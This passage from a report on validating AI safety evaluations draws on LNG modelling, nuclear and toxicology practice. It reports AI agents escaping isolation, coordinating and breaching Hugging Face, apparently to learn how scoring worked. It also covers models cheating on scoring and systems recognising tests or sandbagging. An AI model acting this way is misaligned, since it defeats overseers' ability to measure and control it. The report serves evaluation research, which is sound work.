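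The review has other limits. The team chose influential studies instead of searching systematically, which probably favoured striking positive results. Team members could see AI-generated critiques of the studies, so their scores were not fully independent. The search ended in August 2025, and the studies tested models available by the middle of that year. A finding that those models lacked situational awareness is weak evidence about later models, whereas results from the Burro trials still apply to LNG vapour.

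Better experiments could raise some of the scores, but Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers can ever reach high external validity for the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of whether a model can escape its developer's control would have to give it a real chance to escape. Safer trials and records of real incidents might provide some of the missing data on outcomes.

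### When the test tasks run out

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the time each task took people. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon would fail about half the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

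This works only if there are enough tasks around that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set, which has few tasks that long. Beyond that point, the estimate depends mainly on the shape of the curve.

An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success declines. A model succeeds on 80 percent of four-hour tasks, the longest in the set. The horizon is then 16 hours if b is 1, but 64 hours if b is 0.5. Shorter tasks hardly help to decide between the two values, because the predicted success rates at one hour are 94 and 89 percent, a difference of one task in a set of 20.

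Engineers take the same kind of risk when they use a dispersion model for spills much larger than the 66 cubic metres of Falcon 1. Conservation laws reduce that risk somewhat, but no known law determines how an AI model's success declines with the length of a task, so the curve only summarizes the results so far. The tested range also becomes inadequate faster for AI models than for LNG tanks. New models come out every few months, and each may succeed on tasks that were too hard for the last one, until the set has too few difficult tasks left to measure it.

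Predicting dangerous abilities from a time horizon means extrapolating to different kinds of tasks, not only longer ones. In their review, Uuk and colleagues gave a METR time-horizon study by Kwa and colleagues (2025) cautious scores for all three types of validity. They point to the gap between completing programming tasks and doing something dangerous, such as engineering a weapon or manipulating people, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this gap. A longer horizon on software tasks might be an early sign of those dangerous abilities, but nobody has tested whether it predicts them.

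Estimates also depend on how evaluators score runs in which the model cheats, since counting those runs as successes gives a higher estimate than counting them as failures. In June 2026, METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that differed in how it scored these runs: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR did not consider them robust.

How to count cheating depends on the claim being made. An employer who wants working software should count it as failure, because the model did not do the job. Someone who wants to show that the model cannot do long, dangerous tasks has less reason to, because a model that cheated might have been able to complete the task honestly, and finding a way around the scoring can itself take skill. Two of the three estimates are far above the 16 hours at which METR's figures become unreliable. PHMSA covered Phast's errors with a safety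 factor of two, but the highest of these estimates is at least 23 times the lowest.

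## Data that could safely validate AI evaluations

The most serious AI risks have no accepted reference measure, and researchers cannot release a dangerous system to see what it does. They can still compare evaluations with outcomes that are safer to study, using trials with people, everyday work, systems they have deliberately given a known trait, and records of past incidents.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

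By early 2025, AI language models were beating specialists on written biology tests. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. To measure how much such models help people without training, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, some lasting up to 13 hours. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts working without them on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

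*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could help novices do laboratory work. The study included 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had goals and a stocked laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

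The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together they resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. To keep the trial safe, the researchers used a harmless virus and separated the steps, so no participant carried out a complete workflow. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the forecasts below. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

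| Share completing all three core tasks | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Median forecast, everyone | 27% | 12% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 40% | 30% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although the groups of forecasters were small and the ranking is uncertain. Qualification procedures rely heavily on specialists' judgement, for example when nuclear engineers rank phenomena by their importance in an accident. These forecasts are a reason to check that judgement against outcomes where possible.

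The trial does not establish that the models were useless. The ratio of the two success rates has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Reliably detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would take roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

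The results showed signs of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, and a larger share of the group with models reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

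That range ends just below where the computer-based study's range begins. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that written tests exaggerated how much the models of mid-2025 could help in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also suggests that the benefit may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI systems' scores on subject questions did not reliably translate into laboratory competence.

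Lack of manual skill is only part of the explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went through the participants' chats and notebooks. Before assembling DNA by hand, participants had to choose the right starting materials and method, which they could do entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 participants with access to models as having requested the correct materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the manual part could therefore be as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent implied by the original count.

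The models had often given wrong advice at this stage, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could have a different result. As with reactor tests, a single overall result does not show which part of a prediction was wrong.

A trial like this measures the user as well as the model. In the computer-based study, models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. In the laboratory, 40 percent of the participants with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. A more skilled user might get further, and METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

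Trials are also slow. Four new frontier models came out while this one was running, and setting it up took four people more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR gives for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of written biology questions. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to validate the quicker tests that developers apply to each new model. This would work only if a developer could tighten a model's safeguards after release, because the trial might reveal a danger months later.

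The British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a similar arrangement, in which automated tests come first and worrying results lead to more intensive work, including trials with people. The institute says the extent to which the quick tests can substitute for the slow ones is an open question. Answering it would require a written-test score and a laboratory outcome for each of many models. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely between models, so their trial provides one combined result for mid-2025 models rather than one for each model.

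### Persuasion measured in donations

Persuasion is easier to study safely because the real outcome can be small, quick and harmless. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated it again. AI shifted these ratings 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

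A change in a rating is a test score and may not predict behaviour. Earlier research had found that an AI system's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act. The fourth experiment therefore measured donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

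In this case, AI outperformed the canvassers on both the attitude test and donations. That is encouraging, but it does not show how accurately attitude scores predict donations, because the donation experiment used only one AI model, with instructions written for fundraising. To estimate the prediction error, researchers would need attitude scores and donation results for a range of models, much as PHMSA compares a dispersion model with many gas releases.

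The result also depends heavily on the length and speed of the AI's messages. The AI normally wrote about 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. An evaluation of the unrestricted system would therefore poorly predict its influence on a platform that limits the length and speed of messages.

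The AI's effect on attitudes also fell, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new donation decision. A regulator would therefore need the immediate effect to assess a scam that takes ten minutes, but the later figure to assess the risk to an election months away.

Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also very different from sending savings to a stranger or changing a vote. The participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the donation conversations typically lasted ten minutes. Researchers could raise the stakes somewhat, but they could not ethically let an AI system persuade people to give away their savings to test the prediction.

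### Code that maintainers would accept

Software offers a large supply of outcomes because people review code every day. SWE-bench Verified relies on hidden tests, but on a real project the maintainers, who look after the code, decide whether to accept a repair. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

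The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only about 68 percent. METR treats that figure as the best achievable score, so a model with 34 percent of its repairs accepted gets an adjusted score of 50 percent. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half the repairs that passed the hidden tests.

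Dividing by 68 percent may be too generous an adjustment. It is correct if the maintainers' only mistake is rejecting good repairs, but they may also accept bad ones. If they accept 10 percent of bad repairs and 34 percent of a model's repairs overall, the share that is good is (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41 percent, instead of 50. Noisy human judgments cause the same kind of problem here as noisy animal tests do in toxicology.

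OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, discussed earlier, found the opposite error, in which hidden tests reject correct repairs. OpenAI attributes similar faults in SWE-Bench Pro partly to developers having written the tests to check one specific change, not every acceptable solution. METR's maintainers examined rejected repairs for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid repair, though with so few tasks the true share could be as high as 19 percent. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out in a benchmark's total, so a plausible overall score may hide both.

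The maintainers' decisions are a good reference for judging whether an AI system produces usable code without further help, but they are less suitable for judging whether it could write harmful code. Maintainers rejected some repairs for poor style, which would not matter to an attacker. The models also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. A regulator that subtracted 24 points from a model's score before deciding whether the model was dangerous could underestimate the danger.

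Conclusions can also depend on which outcome is measured. In a study METR published in early 2025, experienced developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models of the time could complete 40 to 52 percent of the benchmark's tasks alone. Neither study includes recent models. The newest model in the review of repairs was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may have changed considerably since.

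### Systems with a planted trait

For traits such as deception, researchers can create their own reference cases by training a system to have the trait, for example by giving it a hidden goal or teaching it to conceal an ability. They then mix it with ordinary systems and give them all to testers who do not know which is which, as in a toxicology study with coded chemicals. Because the organizers know which systems have the trait, they can calculate how often the test finds it and how often it raises a false alarm. The trait can be harmless, and the system can stay in the laboratory.

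Suppose a test detects the trait in 17 of 20 systems where it was planted and wrongly flags 2 of 20 ordinary ones. Its sensitivity is 85 percent, though with only 20 planted systems the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 62 to 97 percent. Its specificity is 90 percent. If 20 of every 1,000 real-world systems had the trait, the test would correctly flag 17 and wrongly flag 98. About 15 percent of its alarms would be correct, but only about 3 of its 885 clean results would be wrong.

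These figures apply to planted traits, which may not resemble traits that arise by accident. Training on a narrow set of examples might leave traces that make a planted trait unusually easy to find. A trait that develops gradually during ordinary training could be spread more widely through the system's behaviour and be harder to notice. Engineers scaling up a wind-tunnel test can calculate which forces they have kept in proportion, but AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate how closely a planted trait matches a natural one.

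The ordinary systems are also a problem, because the organizers know what they planted but cannot be certain that the ordinary systems lack the trait. An apparent false alarm might be a real discovery, as toxicologists found with some of the cell tests' supposed errors when they looked at human data.

Researchers can reduce these problems by planting the same trait in several ways and hiding some of the methods from the people who design the test. If the test detects the trait only when researchers planted it using methods its designers knew about, its score probably reflects the planting method. A poor result is still useful, because a test that cannot find a planted trait gives little reason to trust a clean result on a system whose traits nobody knows.

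### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

Incidents provide data on outcomes that researchers cannot responsibly create. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation was scored.

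An evaluation that tests one agent at a time, in a network the agent supposedly cannot leave, would not measure this behaviour. The agents' interest in the scoring also casts doubt on the scores, because an agent that learns how the scorer works may do well without having the skill being tested.

That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The breaches are some evidence that success on practice networks carries over to real ones, though nobody designed them as an experiment. They also exposed a verification failure, since the test environment did not meet its specification.

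An incident can disprove a claim that a system cannot or will not do something. Calculating an error rate from incidents is much harder, because nobody knows how many comparable opportunities passed without one. Three breaches in 30 attempts would imply a much higher risk than three in 30,000.

The sample is also biased towards incidents that someone notices and is willing to disclose. A company that monitors its systems carefully may report more incidents than a careless one whose systems behave worse. Incidents also depend on access, so a system that can reach the internet has more chances to cause one than an equally capable system that cannot.

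The evaluations themselves also bias the incident data. If a system passes and later causes harm, people learn that the test missed something, but if it fails and the developer withholds it, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm. Incidents can therefore reveal false reassurance but hardly ever false alarms. Toxicologists would have the same difficulty if they gave people only the chemicals that had passed the animal test.

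If developers recorded how many tasks their agents carried out, what access the agents had and how often monitors intervened, researchers could at least calculate rates for similar conditions. AI developers can keep such records more easily than nuclear operators can, because software can log every action an agent takes, although someone still has to recognize which actions matter.

### Trials that are too dangerous, and results that stay secret

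More realistic trials are more likely to cause the harm they measure. Anthropic's breaches happened during evaluations, and the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations from July 23, 2026. The halt was sensible, but it also stopped the collection of data that evaluators would need to judge the next model's ability to break into real networks.

Evaluators therefore use proxies, and the AI Security Institute says they must carefully validate each one with evidence and specialists' help. For the most dangerous abilities, specialists' judgment may be the only validation available. Nuclear engineers face a similar restriction, but they can compare test loops of different sizes and use physical laws to account for the remaining difference from a full-size reactor. Hong and colleagues tested separate tasks, leaving out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, and no formula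 relates success on those tasks to success in a complete project.

Some results may also be too dangerous to publish. Before Hong and colleagues released their findings, an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks and authorized publication. The study's main result was reassuring, but if a trial found that a model helped novices a great deal, the details most useful for checking the study, such as the successful conversations, could serve as instructions.

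Secrecy can also distort the public record. If reviewers tend to clear reassuring results and hold back alarming ones, outsiders who collect the published trials will underestimate the risk. Researchers could limit this by announcing every trial in advance and later publishing at least the number of participants and the size of the effect. Even these figures may be impossible to publish when attackers could learn from a number alone which model to use.

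### How many runs a rare failure needs

Many of the most important failures would be rare, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that a small number of demonstrations cannot be used to estimate rare hazards. The number of runs needed is easy to calculate. If a system fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a perfect record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

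(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 59 runs in a nuclear safety analysis come from the same equation, since 3/59 is about 5 percent.

| Runs without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | About 1 in 20 |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 330 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |

A bound of 1 in 10,000 may still be too weak for a widely used product, because it allows up to 100 failures in a million conversations. A single failure in 30,000 test runs raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the testers would then need about 47,000 runs in total to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

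Thirty thousand short conversations are affordable, since a computer can run many at once. Thirty thousand attempts at a task that takes an agent a full day are far more expensive, and a trial with people cannot include nearly that many. If all 77 participants with language models had failed the core biology tasks, the upper bound on their success rate would still have been about 4 percent. At that rate, many people could still succeed if thousands tried.

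The runs also have to be independent. A tester might write 300 scenarios and run each 100 times. If the system almost always responds to the same scenario in the same way, the 30,000 runs contain little more information than 300, and the bound is closer to 1 in 100. New scenarios therefore add much more information than repetitions, but take more work to write.

The calculation assumes that the testers notice every failure. If their method catches only 85 percent of failures, as in the invented example of planted traits, 30,000 runs with no detected failures give a bound of about 1 in 8,500. That bound is only modestly weaker, but it relies on an estimate of sensitivity that might not apply to natural failures. It also covers only situations like those in the test, and an AI system, unlike LNG vapour, may behave differently when it is being measured.

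### When a system recognizes the test

A system that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. In one experimental OpenAI training run, the model's rate of recognizing tests rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Such a rate may be an underestimate, because a system can recognize a test without showing it.

Suppose a system recognizes a random 20.6 percent of 30,000 test runs as tests and always behaves well in those. About 23,800 runs remain informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises only from 1 to about 1.3 in 10,000. On this assumption, testers could compensate for recognition with more runs.

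However, a system is unlikely to recognize tests at random. A test of serious misconduct often needs an unusual situation, such as a system discovering by chance that it could disable its own monitoring. These situations may look more artificial than a routine request. If the system recognizes exactly the tests in which it would otherwise misbehave, 30,000 clean runs provide almost no evidence about its behaviour in use, and increasing the number to 3 million would not help.

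Testers can compare a system's behaviour in runs where it shows signs of recognizing the test with its behaviour in other runs. A large difference would be a warning, but a small one would prove little if the system often recognizes tests without showing it. Testers can also deliberately train a system to behave well only when it recognizes a test, then measure how often their methods detect this behaviour.

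Another approach is to make the tests more realistic. The AI Security Institute suggests taking prompts directly from recorded conversations when evaluators want to imitate inexperienced users. Such prompts could also make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. But everyday conversations contain few of the situations where a serious failure could happen, so testers would still have to invent most of those.

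## Independence of the data, the analyst and the judge

AI evaluators often write the test scenarios, run them and score the results themselves, and at each step they can unintentionally favour one outcome. The usual remedy is to bring in somebody independent. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) name independence and resources as the central institutional challenges in evaluating AI. A person can be independent in one respect and not in another, so it matters who produced the reference data, whether the developer had already seen them, who ran the model, who judged the result and who paid.

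IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the people checking a system had no part in developing it and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means they answer to a separate organization, choose what to examine and how, and can report their findings without the developer's permission. Financial independence means the developer does not control their budget.

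These categories apply to the people who check a model, so the data need separate attention. A reviewer with all three kinds of independence might still test the model against the same measurements its developer used to build it.

### Who did what for Phast 8.4

| Role | Who filled it | Independent of DNV, the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the reference data | Shell, government laboratories and wind-tunnel researchers | Yes |
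| Writing the protocol and assembling the database | Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory | Yes |
| Withholding the data until DNV had made its predictions | Nobody | No |
| Running the model | DNV | No |
| Judging the results | PHMSA | Partly |

DNV ran none of the 33 experiments in the database, so it had no influence over the measurements. The two models named in the siting rule have closer ties to the data. The Livermore laboratory, which ran 10 of the 15 field trials, also developed the FEM3 family of programs, and the University of Arkansas is home to both DEGADIS and one of the wind tunnels. Researchers who plan a trial with their own model in mind may measure mainly what it predicts, though this is no reason to distrust the readings themselves.

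For Phast 8.4, DNV supplied the results, as the protocol allows, along with several versions of its summary and sensitivity reports, a log of changes and the validation database. PHMSA reviewed this material and assessed the program under the protocol's three stages. Having the developer run the model saves the regulator a lot of work, but DNV's modellers know Phast better than almost anyone, so an engineer at an LNG plant may choose the settings less skilfully and get worse results. PHMSA partly compensates for this in its 2010 bulletin by asking for the input and output files, which let a reviewer repeat a run.

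The environmental assessment lists two DNV modellers, Mike Harper and Frank Hart, as its preparers. Its five reviewers were two more DNV employees, a PHMSA attorney and two members of PHMSA's engineering and research division. DNV's staff helped write the federal document that found their own product safe to approve. The company also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells Phast and planned to stop supporting the old version once PHMSA accepted the new one.

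This does not show that DNV made the decision or that PHMSA failed to check its work. The list of names does not identify who wrote which passage. Federal environmental rules at the time allowed an applicant to prepare such an assessment if the agency evaluated it independently and took responsibility for its contents. The document also reports results that are bad for Phast, including those for Burro 8 and Maplin Sands.

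But one of its arguments, that Phast performed best in the Maplin Sands trial with the steadiest wind, was wrong according to the document's own scores, and the review did not correct it. Nobody from outside the two organizations commented on the draft, and a reviewer with no part in the petition might have noticed the mistake. In the terms of IEEE 1012, PHMSA had managerial and financial independence from DNV, but its technical independence was weaker because so much of the analysis came from DNV.

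The protocol itself had a more independent review. Moore's *NASFM Project on LNG Vapor Dispersion and Source Term Modeling* describes the plans of the National Association of State Fire Marshals, which hired a consulting firm, AcuTech, to manage the work. The association intended to look for missing criteria, suggest other assessment tools if necessary and advise which models suited which scenarios. It represents officials who would have to respond to an accident, so it had good reason to worry about models that underpredict. Its funding came from PHMSA's parent department, so it was financially independent of the model developers and the protocol's designers, but not of the regulator that would use the protocol.

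FERC's 2011 evaluation of DEGADIS came closer to separating the developer from the judge, because FERC neither wrote nor sold the program. But FERC did have some interest in the result, since DEGADIS was already in the siting rule and finding it unsuitable would have complicated FERC's own reviews of LNG terminals.

Independent people also make honest mistakes. The Health and Safety Laboratory had no product among the programs PHMSA was evaluating, but its database contained the wrong fence layout.

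### Predicting before the results are out

The LNG trials have been public for decades, so developers can compare their programs with the measurements while still writing the code. For example, DNV partly blamed the evaporation method in the old version of Phast for its errors at Maplin Sands, and has replaced that method. This is good engineering, but Maplin Sands is no longer a fully independent test of the change.

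DNV does not seem to have tuned Phast closely to the trials. If it had, version 8.4 would probably not have underpredicted all three Maplin Sands trials or done worse on Burro 8 than the previous version. A developer with better scores would be harder to assess, because a reviewer could not easily tell a sound model from one tuned to the trials.

Blind prediction avoids this problem. The organizers of an experiment give the participants its starting conditions but keep the measurements secret until everyone has filed a prediction. Toxicologists do something similar when they send laboratories coded chemicals.

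Nuclear engineers have used blind prediction in some of their International Standard Problems, a series of exercises run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Number 50 used ATLAS, a Korean facility that reproduces a reactor's cooling system at half its height and 1/288 of its volume. The experimenters simulated a break in a line that carries emergency water directly into the reactor vessel. Teams submitted their calculations before the organizers released the measurements, then could use the data to revise their work in an open phase.

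The open phase is useful for finding out what went wrong, but a model's accuracy in that phase is a poor guide to how well it will predict the next case, as the basketball example shows. Suppose the analyst fits g to the two low drops, files a prediction for the 60-metre drop and then sees the result. The analyst then refits g to all three drops, this time letting g take any value, and gets 7.15 m/s².

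| Drop height | Error before seeing the 60 m result (g = 8.7) | Error after refitting (g = 7.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | +0.04 s | +0.19 s |
| 20 m | −0.03 s | +0.20 s |
| 60 m | −0.58 s | −0.19 s |
| 100 m (still unseen) | −1.42 s | −0.92 s |

Refitting cuts the error at 60 metres by two-thirds. Someone who saw only the revised results would expect errors of about 0.2 seconds, but the error at 100 metres is more than four times that. The error in the blind prediction was a better warning of this, and it might also have prompted the analyst to add air resistance. Another blind drop would then have tested the correction.

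Each team can predict an experiment blind only once, so blind testing is expensive when every experiment is a large LNG spill. Wind tunnel tests are cheaper. The LNG database leaves out most of the Hamburg tests, so a regulator could have the developer freeze its program and then predict a selection of them. The developer might have seen those results, but it would have had less reason to tune its program to them. New wind tunnel tests would be completely blind.

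Blind exercises also test the analysts, because participants choose their own inputs and settings. A bad prediction may therefore reflect the analyst's choices more than the program. The result is still useful to a regulator, because the calculations it receives depend on the program and the analyst who runs it.

An AI system under test may have already seen the answers, as some models had with the repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Evaluators therefore have to keep their tasks out of training data as well as away from the developer's staff. They could also file forecasts before release of how a system will behave in ordinary use, such as how often it will make a certain harmless error, and compare them with later records. The 2025 biology trial used forecasts in a similar way. The virologists gave theirs before the results came out, so it was possible to see how far off they were.

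### What the AI laws and pledges require

Several American states now have laws on outside scrutiny of AI. Some of these laws use the term independent verification organization (IVO) for an expert body that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys these laws and proposes a fuller system. The measures below differ in what they require of the tester and of the test.

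| Measure | Status | Independent tester | Validated test method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Required | Not required |
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 2028 | A criterion for designation | Not required, but applicants list their methods |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with registration from 2029 | Required | Not required, but auditors explain any claims of validity |
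| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Expected, with exceptions | Expected, but with no set procedure |
| Company pledges of September 2026 | Voluntary | Promised | Not part of the reported pledges |
| Proposal by Kalkar and colleagues | Proposal of November 2026 | Required | Required once methods mature |

Illinois has the strongest requirement to hire an outside auditor. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. The House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

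The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them. An auditor checks each year whether the developer has complied with this part of the Act. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs.

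Kalkar and colleagues describe these as audits for catastrophic risk assessments, but under the text of the Act, the auditor checks compliance. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to using written biology questions to decide whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The auditor can confirm that the staff asked the questions, applied the threshold and published the required summary. The developer would pass even if scores on those questions poorly predicted success in a laboratory. The auditor has to report the audit's methodology, but the Act does not require anyone to validate the developer's tests.

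The Act requires a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, so a future standard on validating AI evaluations might become part of it. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer that promised in its framework to validate its tests would therefore have to do so, but it could leave that promise out.

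California's SB 813, as chaptered (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which assess AI. Applicants must list the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise and are free from the control of the companies they assess. It could ask for evidence that the proposed methods work, but the law does not require it to. The law also does not require developers to hire an IVO.

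CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill that would have had a state commission develop standards for assessing AI systems. Under an even earlier version, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if it had certification from an approved private body, so a certificate based on a poor test could have protected the developer in court. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a recognized standard is relevant to a lawsuit but does not settle it, which seems safer while so few tests have been validated.

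A companion law, AB 1405, covers people who audit whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. From 2029, they must register before selling their services. Under the independence rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not, for example, evaluate its own work or assign anyone to the audit who had a material role in the audited activity at the company during the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek a job with the company while auditing it.

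The rules on methods are much looser. A registered auditor has to describe the basis for claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its protocols, but only if it makes such claims. Audits must follow widely recognized industry standards where appropriate ones exist. The most useful protection may be the duty to report the audit's limitations, including gaps in the evidence.

Two bills that have not become law deal more with methods. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an Ohio bill would let the state license only IVOs with sufficiently rigorous methods and revoke a licence if the methods became obsolete. Under the federal FRONTIER AI Act, a government centre would develop evaluation standards, and licensed IVOs would assess the largest developers every six months.

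The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible, and to using qualified outside evaluators. They are exempt from using outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search and find nobody suitable. The code comes closer to a validation requirement than the state laws do. But it has nothing like the LNG protocol's common set of reference data and measures of agreement, so each company has considerable freedom in how it demonstrates validity.

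In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed independent evaluators in their companies. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the evaluators would have privileges similar to those of employees and could examine models before release. They would therefore see much more than most outsiders do. However, the companies control the terms, and disagreements have already arisen over the publication of findings. IEEE 1012 uses "embedded" for a weak form of independence, in which people from the developer's own organization work alongside its engineers. Outside evaluators should have more freedom than that, but sharing an office and depending on the company for access could still affect their judgement.

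Access is an obstacle, though. Anyone with a licence for Phast can run it on the Burro trials, while an outside evaluator may need the company's permission to test an AI system. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that almost bought an AI product under a contract that prohibited any "test or review" of it, but got the restriction removed at the last minute. The pledges address this obstacle, but an evaluator with complete access can still use a test that does not measure what it is supposed to.

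### Requiring a sound method as well

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a laboratory to validate any method it has developed itself, any other non-standard method, and any standard method that it modifies or uses outside the intended scope. The laboratory can do this by measuring reference materials with known values, comparing its results with those of other laboratories, or checking how much small changes in the procedure affect the result. For an established method used as written, it only has to show that it can perform the method properly. An accreditation body examines the evidence and accredits the laboratory for particular tests.

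The standard also requires laboratories to be impartial, but a manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify. By contrast, the Illinois law requires an outside auditor but does not require anyone to validate the test. Under a rule like ISO/IEC 17025, an AI evaluator with a new test for deception would have to try it on systems known to deceive and on others believed not to. Without suitable reference systems, the evaluator could still run the test but could not get accreditation for it.

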